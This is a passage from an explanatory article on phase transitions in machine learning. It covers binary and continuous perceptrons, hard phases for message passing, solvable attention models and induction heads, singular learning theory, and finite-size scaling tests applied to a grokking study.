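The two figures differ because an average can be far from the typical value. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, the average number of solutions is 2^100, yet nearly every set of examples has none. A tiny fraction of sets have so many solutions that they determine the average. Physicists call a calculation based on the average number "annealed". To describe a typical set of examples, they average the logarithm of the number, which is much less sensitive to rare cases but harder to compute. They usually use the replica method, which finds the average for n copies of the system, where n is a whole number, and then extends the formula to n = 0. Scardecchia notes that this extension is not rigorous, although proofs have confirmed many of its results.

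### A sudden transition to perfect learning

Random labels follow no rule, so a perceptron can only memorise them. To study learning, physicists use labels generated by a second perceptron, the "teacher". The "student" is given αN random inputs with the teacher's labels, and its weights must reproduce all of those labels. Its error is the probability that its label for a new input differs from the teacher's. In the version with a sudden transition, every weight of both teacher and student is +1 or −1.

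The simplest derivation counts the students that survive the examples. Let R be the overlap between a student's weights and the teacher's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if half of them differ. The number of students with overlap R is the number of ways to choose which weights differ, which for large N is roughly e^(N·H((1+R)/2)), where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p).

This entropy is largest at R = 0, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693. It falls to 0 at R = 1, because only one student is identical to the teacher.

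A perceptron divides the input space in two with a flat boundary perpendicular to its weight vector. Student and teacher disagree on the inputs that lie between their boundaries. The angle between their weight vectors is arccos(R), so if the inputs point in random directions, the student's error is arccos(R)/π. The student therefore survives one example with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, and αN independent examples with probability (1 − arccos(R)/π)^(αN).

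Multiplying the number of students by their chance of survival gives an average of e^(N·G(R)) survivors, where

G(R) = H((1+R)/2) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

The number of survivors grows exponentially with N if G is positive, and survivors become vanishingly rare if G is negative. At R = 1, G is always 0, which corresponds to the one perfect student.

| Overlap R | Error on new inputs | G at α = 1.2 | G at α = 1.45 | G at α = 1.7 |
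|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.139 | −0.312 | −0.485 |
| 0.4 | 37% | 0.058 | −0.057 | −0.172 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.081 | −0.007 | −0.094 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.072 | −0.001 | −0.074 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.013 | −0.026 | −0.065 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | −0.024 | −0.035 | −0.047 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 1.2 examples per weight, a student with 1,000 weights has one perfect setting and about 10³⁵ imperfect survivors with overlaps near 0.6, so a survivor picked at random would get about 30 per cent of new inputs wrong. As α rises, the peak of G falls and moves slowly to the right, reaching zero at α ≈ 1.448, when R is about 0.7. Beyond that point only the perfect student remains, and the error drops from about 25 per cent to zero.

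The overlap jumps to 1 instead of climbing gradually because the examples rule out students very close to the teacher early on. There are few of these students, and a small difference in weights causes a surprisingly large error. With 1,000 weights, a student with one wrong weight disagrees with the teacher on 2 per cent of inputs, so its chance of matching the teacher on 1,450 examples is less than one in a trillion. This leaves a gap in R between the last large group of imperfect students and the perfect one. The transition is first-order because the order parameter has to jump across this gap.

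The annealed figure of 1.448 is also a rigorous upper limit. If the average number of imperfect survivors goes to zero, so does the chance that there are any. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues used this argument in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* to prove that above 1.448 every student that fits the examples is almost certain to be perfect. Standard bounds from learning theory guarantee this only when the number of examples is of order N^(3/2). For a million weights that is around a billion examples, compared with about 1.4 million from the physics argument.

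The real transition comes earlier, because rare sets of examples again inflate the average. In 1990, Géza Györgyi and, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found a discontinuous transition to perfect learning, which the replica method places at about 1.245. Haussler and colleagues say that computer searches through every possible student with up to 32 weights are consistent with this figure. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved that the replica formula is correct and put the transition at 1.249.

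The simple calculation predicts the right kind of transition but misplaces it by about 16 per cent. It may do much worse in other settings. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby found that it works well if the student can represent the teacher's rule exactly, but generally gives the wrong shape for the learning curve if the student cannot.

### When the same kind of task gives a smooth curve

If the weights can take any value, the transition disappears. Students now fill a continuous space, and the volume of those at an angle θ from the teacher is roughly proportional to (sin θ)^N. The quantity to maximise becomes

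G(θ) = ln(sin θ) + α ln(1 − θ/π).

The first term goes to minus infinity as θ goes to zero, because a perfect match takes up no volume. There is no separate perfect student for the solution to jump to. The maximum lies where cot θ = α/(π − θ) and moves smoothly towards zero as α grows. For large α the angle is close to π/α, so the error is close to 1/α. In this calculation the error is 31 per cent at α = 1.45, 16 per cent at α = 5 and 9 per cent at α = 10. Sompolinsky and colleagues likewise found that the error eventually falls as the inverse of the number of examples when the weights are continuous and the training error varies smoothly with them.

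The binary and continuous perceptrons receive the same kind of inputs and compute their outputs in the same way, and both calculations take the number of weights, N, to infinity. Only the binary perceptron's learning curve has a jump, so a large number of parts is not enough to make learning sudden. Whether the curve jumps depends on how the number of students at each level of error compares with the rate at which examples eliminate them.

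Even with continuous weights, the curve may not be smooth. Barbier and colleagues also studied a task with continuous weights in which the student sees the size of the teacher's weighted sum but not its sign. When none of the weights are zero, exact recovery becomes possible at a threshold of one example per weight.

Whether learning has a sharp transition can depend as much on the target rule as on the weights. Haussler and colleagues considered rules of the form "answer yes if all of these inputs are on", where a student must work out which of N inputs belong on the list. Suppose the true list is empty, so that the answer is always yes. Each random example has about half of the inputs switched off, and the student can rule those out. With a million inputs, about 30 candidates remain after 15 examples, and a student that kept all of them would still be wrong almost every time. After 25 examples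 the student has probably ruled out every input, and it then makes no errors. If the true answer is instead always no, with the same inputs and the same set of possible rules, the error falls slowly, roughly as 1/α with a logarithmic correction.

This example also shows that sharpness depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. The switch takes a handful of examples whatever the number of inputs N, but the number of examples needed to reach it grows as log₂ N. The switch therefore narrows to a step in the limit of large N if the axis shows the number of examples divided by log₂ N, but not if it shows the number of examples itself.

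### When the data are sufficient but the student still fails

In the binary teacher–student problem, the examples determine the teacher completely once there are more than about 1.25 of them per weight. Testing every possible student to find the teacher is infeasible, because with 1,000 weights there are about 10³⁰¹ students. The best efficient method that Barbier and colleagues knew of needs about 1.49 examples per weight. They call the range between these two thresholds the "hard phase".

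Their method is approximate message passing, which keeps an estimate of each weight, usually between −1 and +1, and repeatedly adjusts all the estimates to fit the examples better. In a very large system, a simple equation predicts the overlap with the teacher after each round. The overlap starts low and rises until it reaches a fixed point, a value that the equation leaves unchanged. These fixed points are also the stationary points of the free energy. In the hard phase, two fixed points matter, one with perfect overlap and one with poor overlap, and the algorithm reaches the poor one first and stops there. At α ≈ 1.493 the poor fixed point becomes unstable, and the algorithm continues until it recovers the teacher's weights.

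This effect has a counterpart in matter. Very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C, although ice has the lower free energy, because nothing starts the freezing. Physicists call such a state metastable. Kinzel describes a version of the problem in which the student learns by making random changes to its weights at a high temperature T. The perfect state has the lowest free energy once α/T exceeds 1.69, but the poor state remains a local minimum until α/T reaches 2.08. Between these values, the result depends on where the student starts. Kinzel also reports that the transition shows hysteresis, which means it happens at a different value of α/T when α/T is rising than when it is falling.

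Barbier and colleagues conjectured that no efficient algorithm does better in the hard phase. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, compare such a network to a cryptographic one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can compute the labels quickly, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the weights from the labels. They study a perceptron whose output flips back and forth as its weighted sum increases. As the flipping gets faster, the number of examples that message passing needs grows without limit, while the number needed to determine the teacher falls towards one per weight.

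Ordinary training methods can do even worse. Barbier and colleagues tested a rule whose answer depends on whether the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction. In theory, the best possible learner goes from guessing to making no errors at one example per weight, and message passing succeeds above about 1.57 examples per weight. A standard neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately and needed considerably more examples and many more training steps.

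### What equilibrium theory says about training

The figure of 1.245 for the transition to perfect learning comes from equilibrium theory. When the student must fit every example, equilibrium means choosing it at random, with equal probability, from all the students that do. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* states that the theory is valid for random learning procedures that end in this kind of distribution. Most practical training procedures are not designed to produce one, and there is now good evidence that successful procedures pick very unusual solutions.

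The clearest evidence comes from the storage problem with binary weights and random labels. At every load above zero, almost every solution is isolated, so reaching any other solution means changing a fixed fraction of all the weights. Several efficient algorithms still find solutions, even though a nearly correct setting of the weights gives no sign that an isolated solution is close. Li and Schoenbach cite one that provably works up to 0.327 examples per weight, far below the capacity of 0.833.

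The explanation seems to be that these algorithms find rare solutions with many others nearby. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proved part of this for algorithms whose output barely changes when the examples change slightly. Such an algorithm finds an isolated solution at most about 84 per cent of the time. That limit is weak, but the paper also showed that such an algorithm almost never finds an isolated solution if it almost always finds some solution.

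Li and Schoenbach proved a stronger result for algorithms that set the weights one at a time and cannot revise them. The chance that such an algorithm ends at an isolated solution goes to zero as the number of weights grows, even with unlimited computing time. When only a few weights remain, at most one isolated solution is consistent with the weights already set, so every remaining choice would have to be right.

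Something similar happens when there is a teacher to learn from. Scardecchia describes four algorithms that can solve the binary problem except between roughly 1.0 and 1.5 examples per weight. In the part of this window below the transition at 1.245, exponentially many students fit the examples, but the algorithms fail to find any. Where the algorithms succeed, their students have more solutions nearby and make fewer errors on new inputs than equilibrium theory predicts.

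A trained student may therefore improve later than the equilibrium theory predicts, because it gets stuck in a poor state, or it may do better before the transition than the typical student the theory describes. The equilibrium calculation is still useful for working out what the data make possible. Below 1.245, no algorithm can identify the teacher, because too many other students fit the examples equally well. To predict when a student trained by a particular method will improve, one has to analyse the method itself, as Barbier and colleagues did for message passing.

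Deriving a phase transition is much harder for deep networks. Gabrié and colleagues describe the path a training algorithm takes through a complicated landscape of possible weights as "only minimally understood". They call it a major challenge to extend the theory to teachers and students with many wide layers, and much of the progress on depth has come from simplified linear networks or untrained ones. It is also unclear what to use as an order parameter. For a perceptron, the overlap R with the teacher is an obvious choice, but Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, matches concepts from spin-glass physics with those of neural networks and finds no counterpart for the order parameter.

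## Do transformers have phase transitions that theory can derive?

Physicists have derived phase transitions in small networks built around attention, the central operation of a transformer. They used the same methods as for the perceptron, and the control parameter is again the amount of training data. These networks are far simpler than language models, but one learns a step that language models also use.

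### Attention and induction heads

A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it scores every position, converts the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average of the vectors. It usually computes the weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. In a text of 25 tokens with equal scores, every position has a weight of 4 per cent and the head averages the whole text. If one score is far above the others, the head copies from that position.

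Two attention heads in different layers can combine to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the vector of the next token, so the vector for "Lovelace" also records that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the head in the later layer attends to the position whose vector records "Ada" as the previous token. That position holds "Lovelace", and the head makes that word more likely to come next. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

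Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the later head, which they call an induction head, in 34 transformers. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during a short period when the models gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They called this a "phase change" because it shows up as a bump in the training loss, and they did not take an infinite limit. In small models, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads are responsible for it is mainly correlational.

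### Copying the previous token

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived a transition for the earlier head's task of copying the previous token. Their main example uses sequences of 25 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of five. The correct answer at each position is the token before it, except at the first position, where it is the last token in the sequence. The network has one layer and one attention head, so the ideal solution puts all the attention weight on the previous position.

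The theory is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which gives every setting of the network's parameters a probability before training and favours small parameter values. The training examples then raise the probability of settings that predict the right answers. Many settings produce the same attention pattern, so Lavie and colleagues added up their probabilities to get the probability of each pattern G, which is proportional to e^(−S(G)). One part of S falls as the pattern fits the examples better, and another rises as the pattern becomes less typical of the prior. The fit counts for more as the number of training sequences, P, increases.

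A pattern for 25 tokens has 625 weights. Because the task treats all positions alike, Lavie and colleagues could reduce these to a mixture of two patterns:

G = c₁ × (uniform attention) + c₂ × (attention to the previous token).

The amounts c₁ and c₂ are the order parameters. In the limit considered, a large factor multiplies S, so nearly all of the probability concentrates where S is lowest. Finding the phase then means finding the values of c₁ and c₂ that minimize S, much as the mean-field magnet settles at the minimum of its free energy.

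Softmax attention weights must add up to 1, so more copying means less uniform attention, and one order parameter is enough to describe both. The landscape has two minima, one with almost uniform attention and one with strong copying. The copying minimum deepens as P increases. At about P = 300 it becomes the lower of the two and the order parameter jumps, which makes this a first-order transition.

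The shape of the softmax function helps explain the two valleys. To copy, the head must score the previous position higher than the other 24.

| Lead in score | Weight on the previous token | Square of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 24% | 4 |
| 3 | 46% | 9 |
| 4 | 69% | 16 |
| 5 | 86% | 25 |

The prior penalises a lead roughly in proportion to its square. As the lead grows, the fit to the examples improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as copying nears perfection. An intermediate lead can therefore be worse than either a small one, which incurs little penalty, or a large one, which fits the examples well.

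Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights, divided by the sequence length, so the weights can all be zero. Below about 23 training sequences they are, and the head does nothing. Beyond that point there is a continuous transition: c₁ grows from zero, and the head begins to average the whole sequence. The average shows how often each token occurs, which helps somewhat in guessing the previous token. Around P = 322, c₂ starts to grow strongly, and copying gradually replaces averaging.

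That later change is only a crossover. Reversing the signs of both order parameters doesn't change S, just as flipping every spin doesn't change a magnet's energy. The first transition breaks this symmetry, leaving no exact symmetry for a second one to break. Lavie and colleagues note that the crossover can still look sharp in a finite experiment. The same copying skill can therefore develop through a phase transition or a crossover, depending on one function in the network.

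### How well the copying theory was tested

Lavie and colleagues compared the theory with real networks with vectors of 10,000 numbers, training ten networks for each of 14 values of P. They first used Adam, a standard training method. They then added random noise to the training steps so that training eventually visits parameter settings in proportion to their Bayesian probability. For softmax attention, both methods gave a jump close to the predicted one. When they varied the sequence length and vocabulary size, the threshold moved as the formulas predict, which is stronger evidence than a match at a single threshold.

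Every softmax run with Adam reached the lowest valley, although a first-order transition could have trapped training in the old one, as happens to some algorithms in the hard phase of the binary perceptron. Some linear-attention runs got stuck in a worse valley, and Lavie and colleagues left these out of the Adam results. They selected runs by loss rather than by agreement with the theory, but the linear-attention results still describe successful training, not typical training. The Bayesian sampling is not a fully independent check, because each run started from the solution Adam had found. Given unlimited time, the starting point would not matter, but a slow sampler may stay close to it.

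The location of the first linear transition is less certain. The theory puts it at about 23 sequences, but the description of the experiments gives about 100, and the tested values in this range were 20, 60 and 100.

The derivation first takes the vector length to infinity, then the sequence length and the noise in the answers. It also replaces the actual training examples with an average over all possible ones, which is a good approximation only when the noise is large compared with the network's errors. The network is given the correct answer at every position, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next token. The theory covers only half of the induction mechanism. Lavie and colleagues say the natural next step is a two-layer network, partly because the second layer might change the kind of transition.

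They argue that the onset of copying in softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", because the order parameter shows no sign of the jump beforehand. In a continuous transition, fluctuations grow as the transition approaches. But their own formula predicts the softmax threshold from sequence length, vocabulary size and noise, so the jump is hard to foresee only for someone who observes the network without a theory of it. Even that observer might see a sign, because the copying valley exists before it becomes the lowest, and a network that starts there with slightly too little data might stay there.

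### From word position to word meaning

Two years earlier, *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) presented the first solvable attention model with a derived phase transition. A student with one attention layer learns from a teacher that mixes the words of a sentence, which has two words in the worked case. Part of the mixing depends only on position, with each word taking 60 per cent from itself and 40 per cent from the other. The rest depends on the words' content, which Cui and colleagues call their meaning, although each word is a random vector.

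The control parameter is the number of training sentences n divided by d, the length of the word vectors. Both go to infinity with their ratio fixed. There are two order parameters. The overlap θ measures how closely the student's weights match the teacher's content-dependent weights, and m measures how closely they match the signal that marks position. Cui and colleagues found two minima of the training loss:

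- a positional solution, with m above zero and θ = 0
- a semantic solution, with θ above zero and m = 0.

The positional solution has the lower loss when there are few examples per dimension, but the best solution jumps to the semantic one once that number passes a threshold. The threshold rises as the teacher relies more on position, because the dependence on content is then harder to detect. Below the threshold, attention does worse than a simpler layer that can use only position, and it starts to do better only at or above the threshold.

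These results describe the loss landscape and don't predict which solution training will reach. In experiments with vectors of 1,000 numbers, gradient descent agreed with the theory when it started close to the predicted solution. Starting close to the semantic solution required using the teacher's weights, which no real learner has. From random starting points, training could end in either minimum or get stuck somewhere else.

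Troiani, Cui and colleagues later extended the analysis to networks with several attention layers in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025). In a two-layer network, each layer becomes learnable at a different amount of data. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) removes the earlier restriction to very narrow attention matrices and derives transitions that depend on the amount of data, sequence length and matrix width.

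Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, studied how several heads divide up a task. The network must pick out the one informative token in a sequence of noise. In one version, that token carries two hidden signals, a constant one and one that flips sign at random between sequences. With little data, two heads learn the same pattern and detect only the constant signal. Above a threshold amount of data, they split, and each adapts to one sign of the flipping signal. The difference between the heads grows from zero without a jump, so the transition is continuous. When there are several signals of different strengths, the heads learn them from strongest to weakest, with a separate transition for each.

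In these experiments, training from random starting points reached the predicted solutions, which Cui and colleagues could not achieve reliably. Catteau and colleagues also found a regime in which two heads come to differ without learning anything more about the signals, because each fits different noise in the training data. A difference between heads is therefore not enough to show that they have specialised usefully, so the order parameter has to measure how well each head matches the signal.

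Catteau and colleagues also connected the amount of data to training time. Early in training, the part of a head's weights that matches the strongest signal grows exponentially, at a rate set by the curvature of the loss at the starting point. In the right limits, the same curvature sets the number of examples at which specialisation becomes the best solution. With suitable scaling, the time and the number of examples in these limits both equal one divided by the curvature. The link covers only the first specialisation. The training result requires vanishingly small starting weights and fresh data at every step, and the data result requires a very strong penalty on large weights. The researchers add that other sudden changes in training may have no counterpart when the amount of data varies.

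### Singular learning theory

Each of these calculations needs its own model of the data and the network. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is more general. It applies to models in which different parameter settings can produce exactly the same behaviour, including nearly all neural networks. It divides the possible settings into regions, each around one kind of solution, and compares the regions' probabilities after n examples.

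The main formula follows from a short argument. Let L be the lowest loss in a region. A setting whose loss is higher than L by ε becomes less probable by a factor of e^(−nε), so after n examples only settings within about 1/n of the best still count. The fraction of the region within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε is small. Setting ε to 1/n gives the region a total probability proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its free energy, the negative logarithm of this, is about

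F = nL + λ ln n.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. In the simplest cases it is half the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters raises the loss. Directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing to λ, so a huge network can have a small λ if most of its directions are of this kind.

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Since n grows faster than ln n, the most important factor shifts from complexity to loss as the amount of data grows. For example, a simple region might have L = 0.11 and λ = 5, and a complex one L = 0.10 and λ = 20.

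| Examples n | F of the simple region | F of the complex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 144.5 | 238.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,146.1 | 1,184.2 |
| 14,400 | 1,631.9 | 1,631.5 |
| 20,000 | 2,249.5 | 2,198.1 |

Near n = 14,400, the complex region becomes more probable than the simple one, though neither solution itself changes. The odds go from ten to one for the simple region to ten to one for the complex one over about 500 examples, or 3.6 per cent of the threshold. The switch is smooth, as it must be at any finite n. It gets narrower relative to the threshold as the difference in complexity grows, so a truly sharp transition requires a series of problems in which that difference increases without limit.

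### A test on a toy network

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network that compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. The network is not a transformer. It assigns each input an arrow in a plane, and in many of its solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth. A hexagon represents all six but has three fewer parameters free to vary, which raises λ by 1.5.

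The pentagon has L = 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has L = 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon also needs larger weights, which the prior makes less likely, and this adds a constant of about 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's. The two are then equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. When Chen and colleagues sampled parameter settings according to their Bayesian probability, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

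This is a good result for a formula that is only accurate for large n, but it depends heavily on the constant, without which the prediction would be about 445. The switch is also much less sharp than in the example above, so calling it a phase transition stretches the physical meaning of the term. By the same formula, the odds take about 250 examples to go from ten to one for the pentagon to ten to one for the hexagon, a wide range around 601.

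A more serious objection, which Chen and colleagues raise themselves, is that Bayesian transitions have "no necessary relation" to transitions during training. In a Bayesian transition, the best-supported solution changes as the number of examples changes. A training run usually has a fixed set of examples and changes the parameters step by step. It can stay in one region of parameter settings even when a different region is more probable, if the two are far apart or a barrier of high loss separates them. Chen and colleagues never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon, the theory's clearest success, in their ordinary training runs.

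Those runs did show other sudden changes, with long plateaus in the loss and quick drops between them. The plateaus matched known solutions, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker connection, that every transition seen in training has an underlying Bayesian transition, but a Bayesian transition need not appear in training. Their calculations suggested an underlying Bayesian transition for most of the changes they saw and were inconclusive for two.

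The connection between singular learning theory and staged training is still unproven. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to staged training, including that of transformers. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the parameter values near each point of a training run as a separate small Bayesian model, which makes the theory's quantities measurable but assumes part of the connection. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested several of the theory's predictions on toy networks. Some results matched known scaling laws, while others deviated from the theory.

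### How far these models are from a language model

All of these studies use a small task, specify which quantities must become large, and name an order parameter.

| Study | Task | What becomes large | Order parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavie and colleagues | Copy the previous token | Vector length, then sequence length and noise | Amounts of uniform and copying attention |
| Cui and colleagues | Imitate a teacher that mixes words | Vector length and number of examples, in a fixed ratio | Match with position and with content |
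| Catteau and colleagues | Find the informative token | Vector length and number of examples, in a fixed ratio | Match of each head with each signal |
| Chen and colleagues | Compress and reconstruct six inputs | Number of examples | Number of corners of the polygon |

A large language model can have hundreds of layers, and it learns many skills at once from natural text. Choosing an order parameter for such a network is still difficult with singular learning theory. The theory's formula covers any suitable region, but researchers must first find the regions and work out L and λ for each. Chen and colleagues could do this because the solutions were polygons.

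The overall loss may not help find the right quantity either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a sharp change in loss or accuracy does not imply an abrupt change in any single component of a network. It also says that the link between specialising heads and training plateaus is not fully established for realistic transformers.

None of these derivations produces a transition by making the network bigger. Lavie and colleagues assume infinitely long vectors and vary the data. In the models of Cui and Catteau, the control parameter is the number of examples per dimension, so lengthening the vectors without adding data moves the network away from the more capable phase. Similarly, adding units to a Hopfield network while keeping the number of patterns fixed moves it away from collapse. Developers usually increase data and model size together, so these theories would need to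 predict how the threshold for a given skill moves when both grow.

Catteau and colleagues took a step towards real text by training small versions of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, on different amounts of text. Attention heads that track grammar appeared over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. The researchers considered this strong support for a phase transition, but acknowledged that finite experiments cannot establish one. They varied the amount of data for only one model size, and suggested repeating the experiment with several sizes.

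## How can a phase transition be told from a steep curve?

Researchers can tell a phase transition from a crossover by repeating an experiment at several system sizes, as Catteau and colleagues suggested. A single steep curve isn't enough, because either kind of change can produce it. Suppose a network's accuracy rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the share of examples used for training goes from 0.35 to 0.45, a width of 0.10. If systems two and four times as large have widths of 0.05 and 0.025, the width is shrinking towards zero, as it would in a phase transition. If their widths are 0.08 and 0.075, the width is levelling off, and the change is a crossover.

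### The tests, in order

Sharpening comes first. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual formula for it. Near the critical value λc, the measured quantity A should depend on size s and control parameter λ only through one combination,

A = F((λ − λc)·s^(1/ν)),

apart from corrections that fade as s grows. F is the same curve for every size, and the width of the change shrinks as s^(−1/ν). In the example where doubling the size halves the width, ν is 1.

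A crossover can also sharpen for a while before it levels off, so physicists next look at the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the angle brackets mean an average over many measurements. In a large magnet above Tc, m follows a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ equals 3⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. Well below Tc, m is nearly always close to one of two opposite values, ⟨m⁴⟩ is about equal to ⟨m²⟩², and U is about 2/3. The table gives U for a magnet in which every spin acts equally on every other, the case where mean-field theory becomes exact for large systems.

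| Temperature | U for 100 spins | U for 10,000 spins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Tc | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Tc | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 Tc | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The larger magnet has a lower U above Tc and a higher U below it, so the two curves cross close to Tc. The crossing moves closer to Tc as the magnets get larger. Spins that don't interact have U = 2/(3N) at every temperature, so their curves never cross. The test needs no fitted exponents, so it is hard to pass by adjusting a formula.

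The third test uses the susceptibility, which measures fluctuations and equals N times the variance of m. Its peak keeps growing with system size at a phase transition but levels off at a crossover. For independent spins in zero field, the susceptibility is 1 for any N. For the magnet in the table at Tc, it is about 11 with 100 spins and about 117 with 10,000.

The question of whether a transition is first-order or continuous arises only if the system passes these tests. At a first-order transition, the system is in one phase or the other, so the distribution of measured m has two peaks, which remain separated as the system grows. The Binder cumulant may also dip well below zero.

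### Bi and colleagues' test of grokking

Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples, is the best-studied candidate for a phase transition in trained networks. The usual task is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p. If p is 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are p² possible sums, and the network trains on a fraction f of them. As Zhao notes, parts of the final solution grow inside the network before its accuracy on the other sums jumps, so the jump is the late, visible result of a slower change.

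Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, objected that people had called grokking a phase transition without specifying a size variable or a suitable order parameter. They used p as the size and f as the control parameter, then applied the physicists' tests in order.

Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal representations are. They fed the network sums it had not trained on, recorded the resulting vectors of 128 numbers, and found the directions in which these vectors varied most. The order parameter, which they call the spectral head–tail contrast, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the variance in the top five directions and the variance in all the others. It is 0 if the two are equal, 2.2 if the top five have 90 per cent of the variance, and 4.6 if they have 99 per cent. Using the top three directions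 led to the same conclusion, but using ten weakened it.

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) delayed grokking by mixing a network's representations during training to keep them spread out. The delay is separate evidence that this kind of concentration matters. It supports the choice of order parameter, but it can't show whether the change becomes sharp in a large system.

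Bi and colleagues trained the same small two-layer transformer in every run. They did a broad sweep, then a finer one near the suspected threshold, for a total of 9,800 runs on addition.

| | Coarse sweep | Finer sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes p | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions f | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Runs per condition | 50 | 50 |
| Binder curves cross near | f = 0.390 | f = 0.418 |
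| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| ΔAIC in favour of continued growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The contrast rose more steeply with f as p increased, and the Binder curves crossed near a common fraction. Bi and colleagues compared two formulas for the height of the fluctuation peak, a power of p that grows without limit and a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both formulas have two parameters, so their scores differed only because of fit. If each prime supplied one peak, the levelling-off curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law in the coarse sweep and 16 times in the finer one.

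The two sweeps did not determine the order of the transition. The coarse sweep suggested a continuous one. In the finer sweep, the Binder cumulant U had negative minima for the two largest primes, which points to a first-order transition, but the 50 runs at each setting formed a single peak rather than the two expected at such a transition. A few runs with unusually high contrast can make U negative, because U depends on the fourth power of the contrast. If 49 runs have a contrast of 1 and one has a contrast of 4, U is −0.2.

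Subtraction and multiplication passed the same tests on the coarse grid, with crossings near 0.465 and 0.431 and ΔAIC values of 9.2 and 8.7.

### Weak points

The choice of p is the most debatable step. Bi and colleagues argue that changing a network's width or depth produces a different kind of model, whereas changing p enlarges one family of tasks and leaves everything else unchanged. But in a magnet, N is the number of interacting parts, and here the number of parts in the network stays fixed while the problem grows. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the network's capacity might become the bottleneck if p goes far beyond the tested range. The definition of a phase transition depends on the limit of infinite p, so it is a problem that the meaning of this limit is unclear for a network of fixed size.

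Enlarging the task also reduces how many times a run repeats each training example, because every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples each. At f = 0.4, the training set has about 1,100 sums when p is 53 and about 63,000 when p is 397. A full-length run goes through the smaller set about 18,000 times and the larger one about 325 times. Some of the large-p runs that never grokked might have done so with more steps.

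The crossing moved by 0.028 between sweeps, which is less than the spread in the first sweep but more than the spread in the second. Neither sweep alone showed a significant drift with p. The coarse grid may explain the shift, since its fractions around the threshold were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, and Bi and colleagues had to interpolate between them. They also chose to count only the crossings in the main cluster, and a rougher analysis of the coarse sweep gave 0.411. A slow drift towards larger f is still possible, and ruling it out would require testing larger primes.

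They acknowledge that their case against a crossover relies on a single alternative formula, 1 − e^(−bp). A crossover could level off more gradually than that, or only at some p above 397, the largest prime tested, which is only 7.5 times the smallest.

Bi and colleagues' use of the term "susceptibility" is also a problem. They multiplied the variance by the number of runs, which was always 50, whereas physicists multiply it by the number of parts. The increase therefore came only from the variance between runs. The variance of a magnetisation can't exceed 1, but the contrast is a logarithm, so its variance has no such limit and could grow simply because successful runs reach higher values when p is larger.

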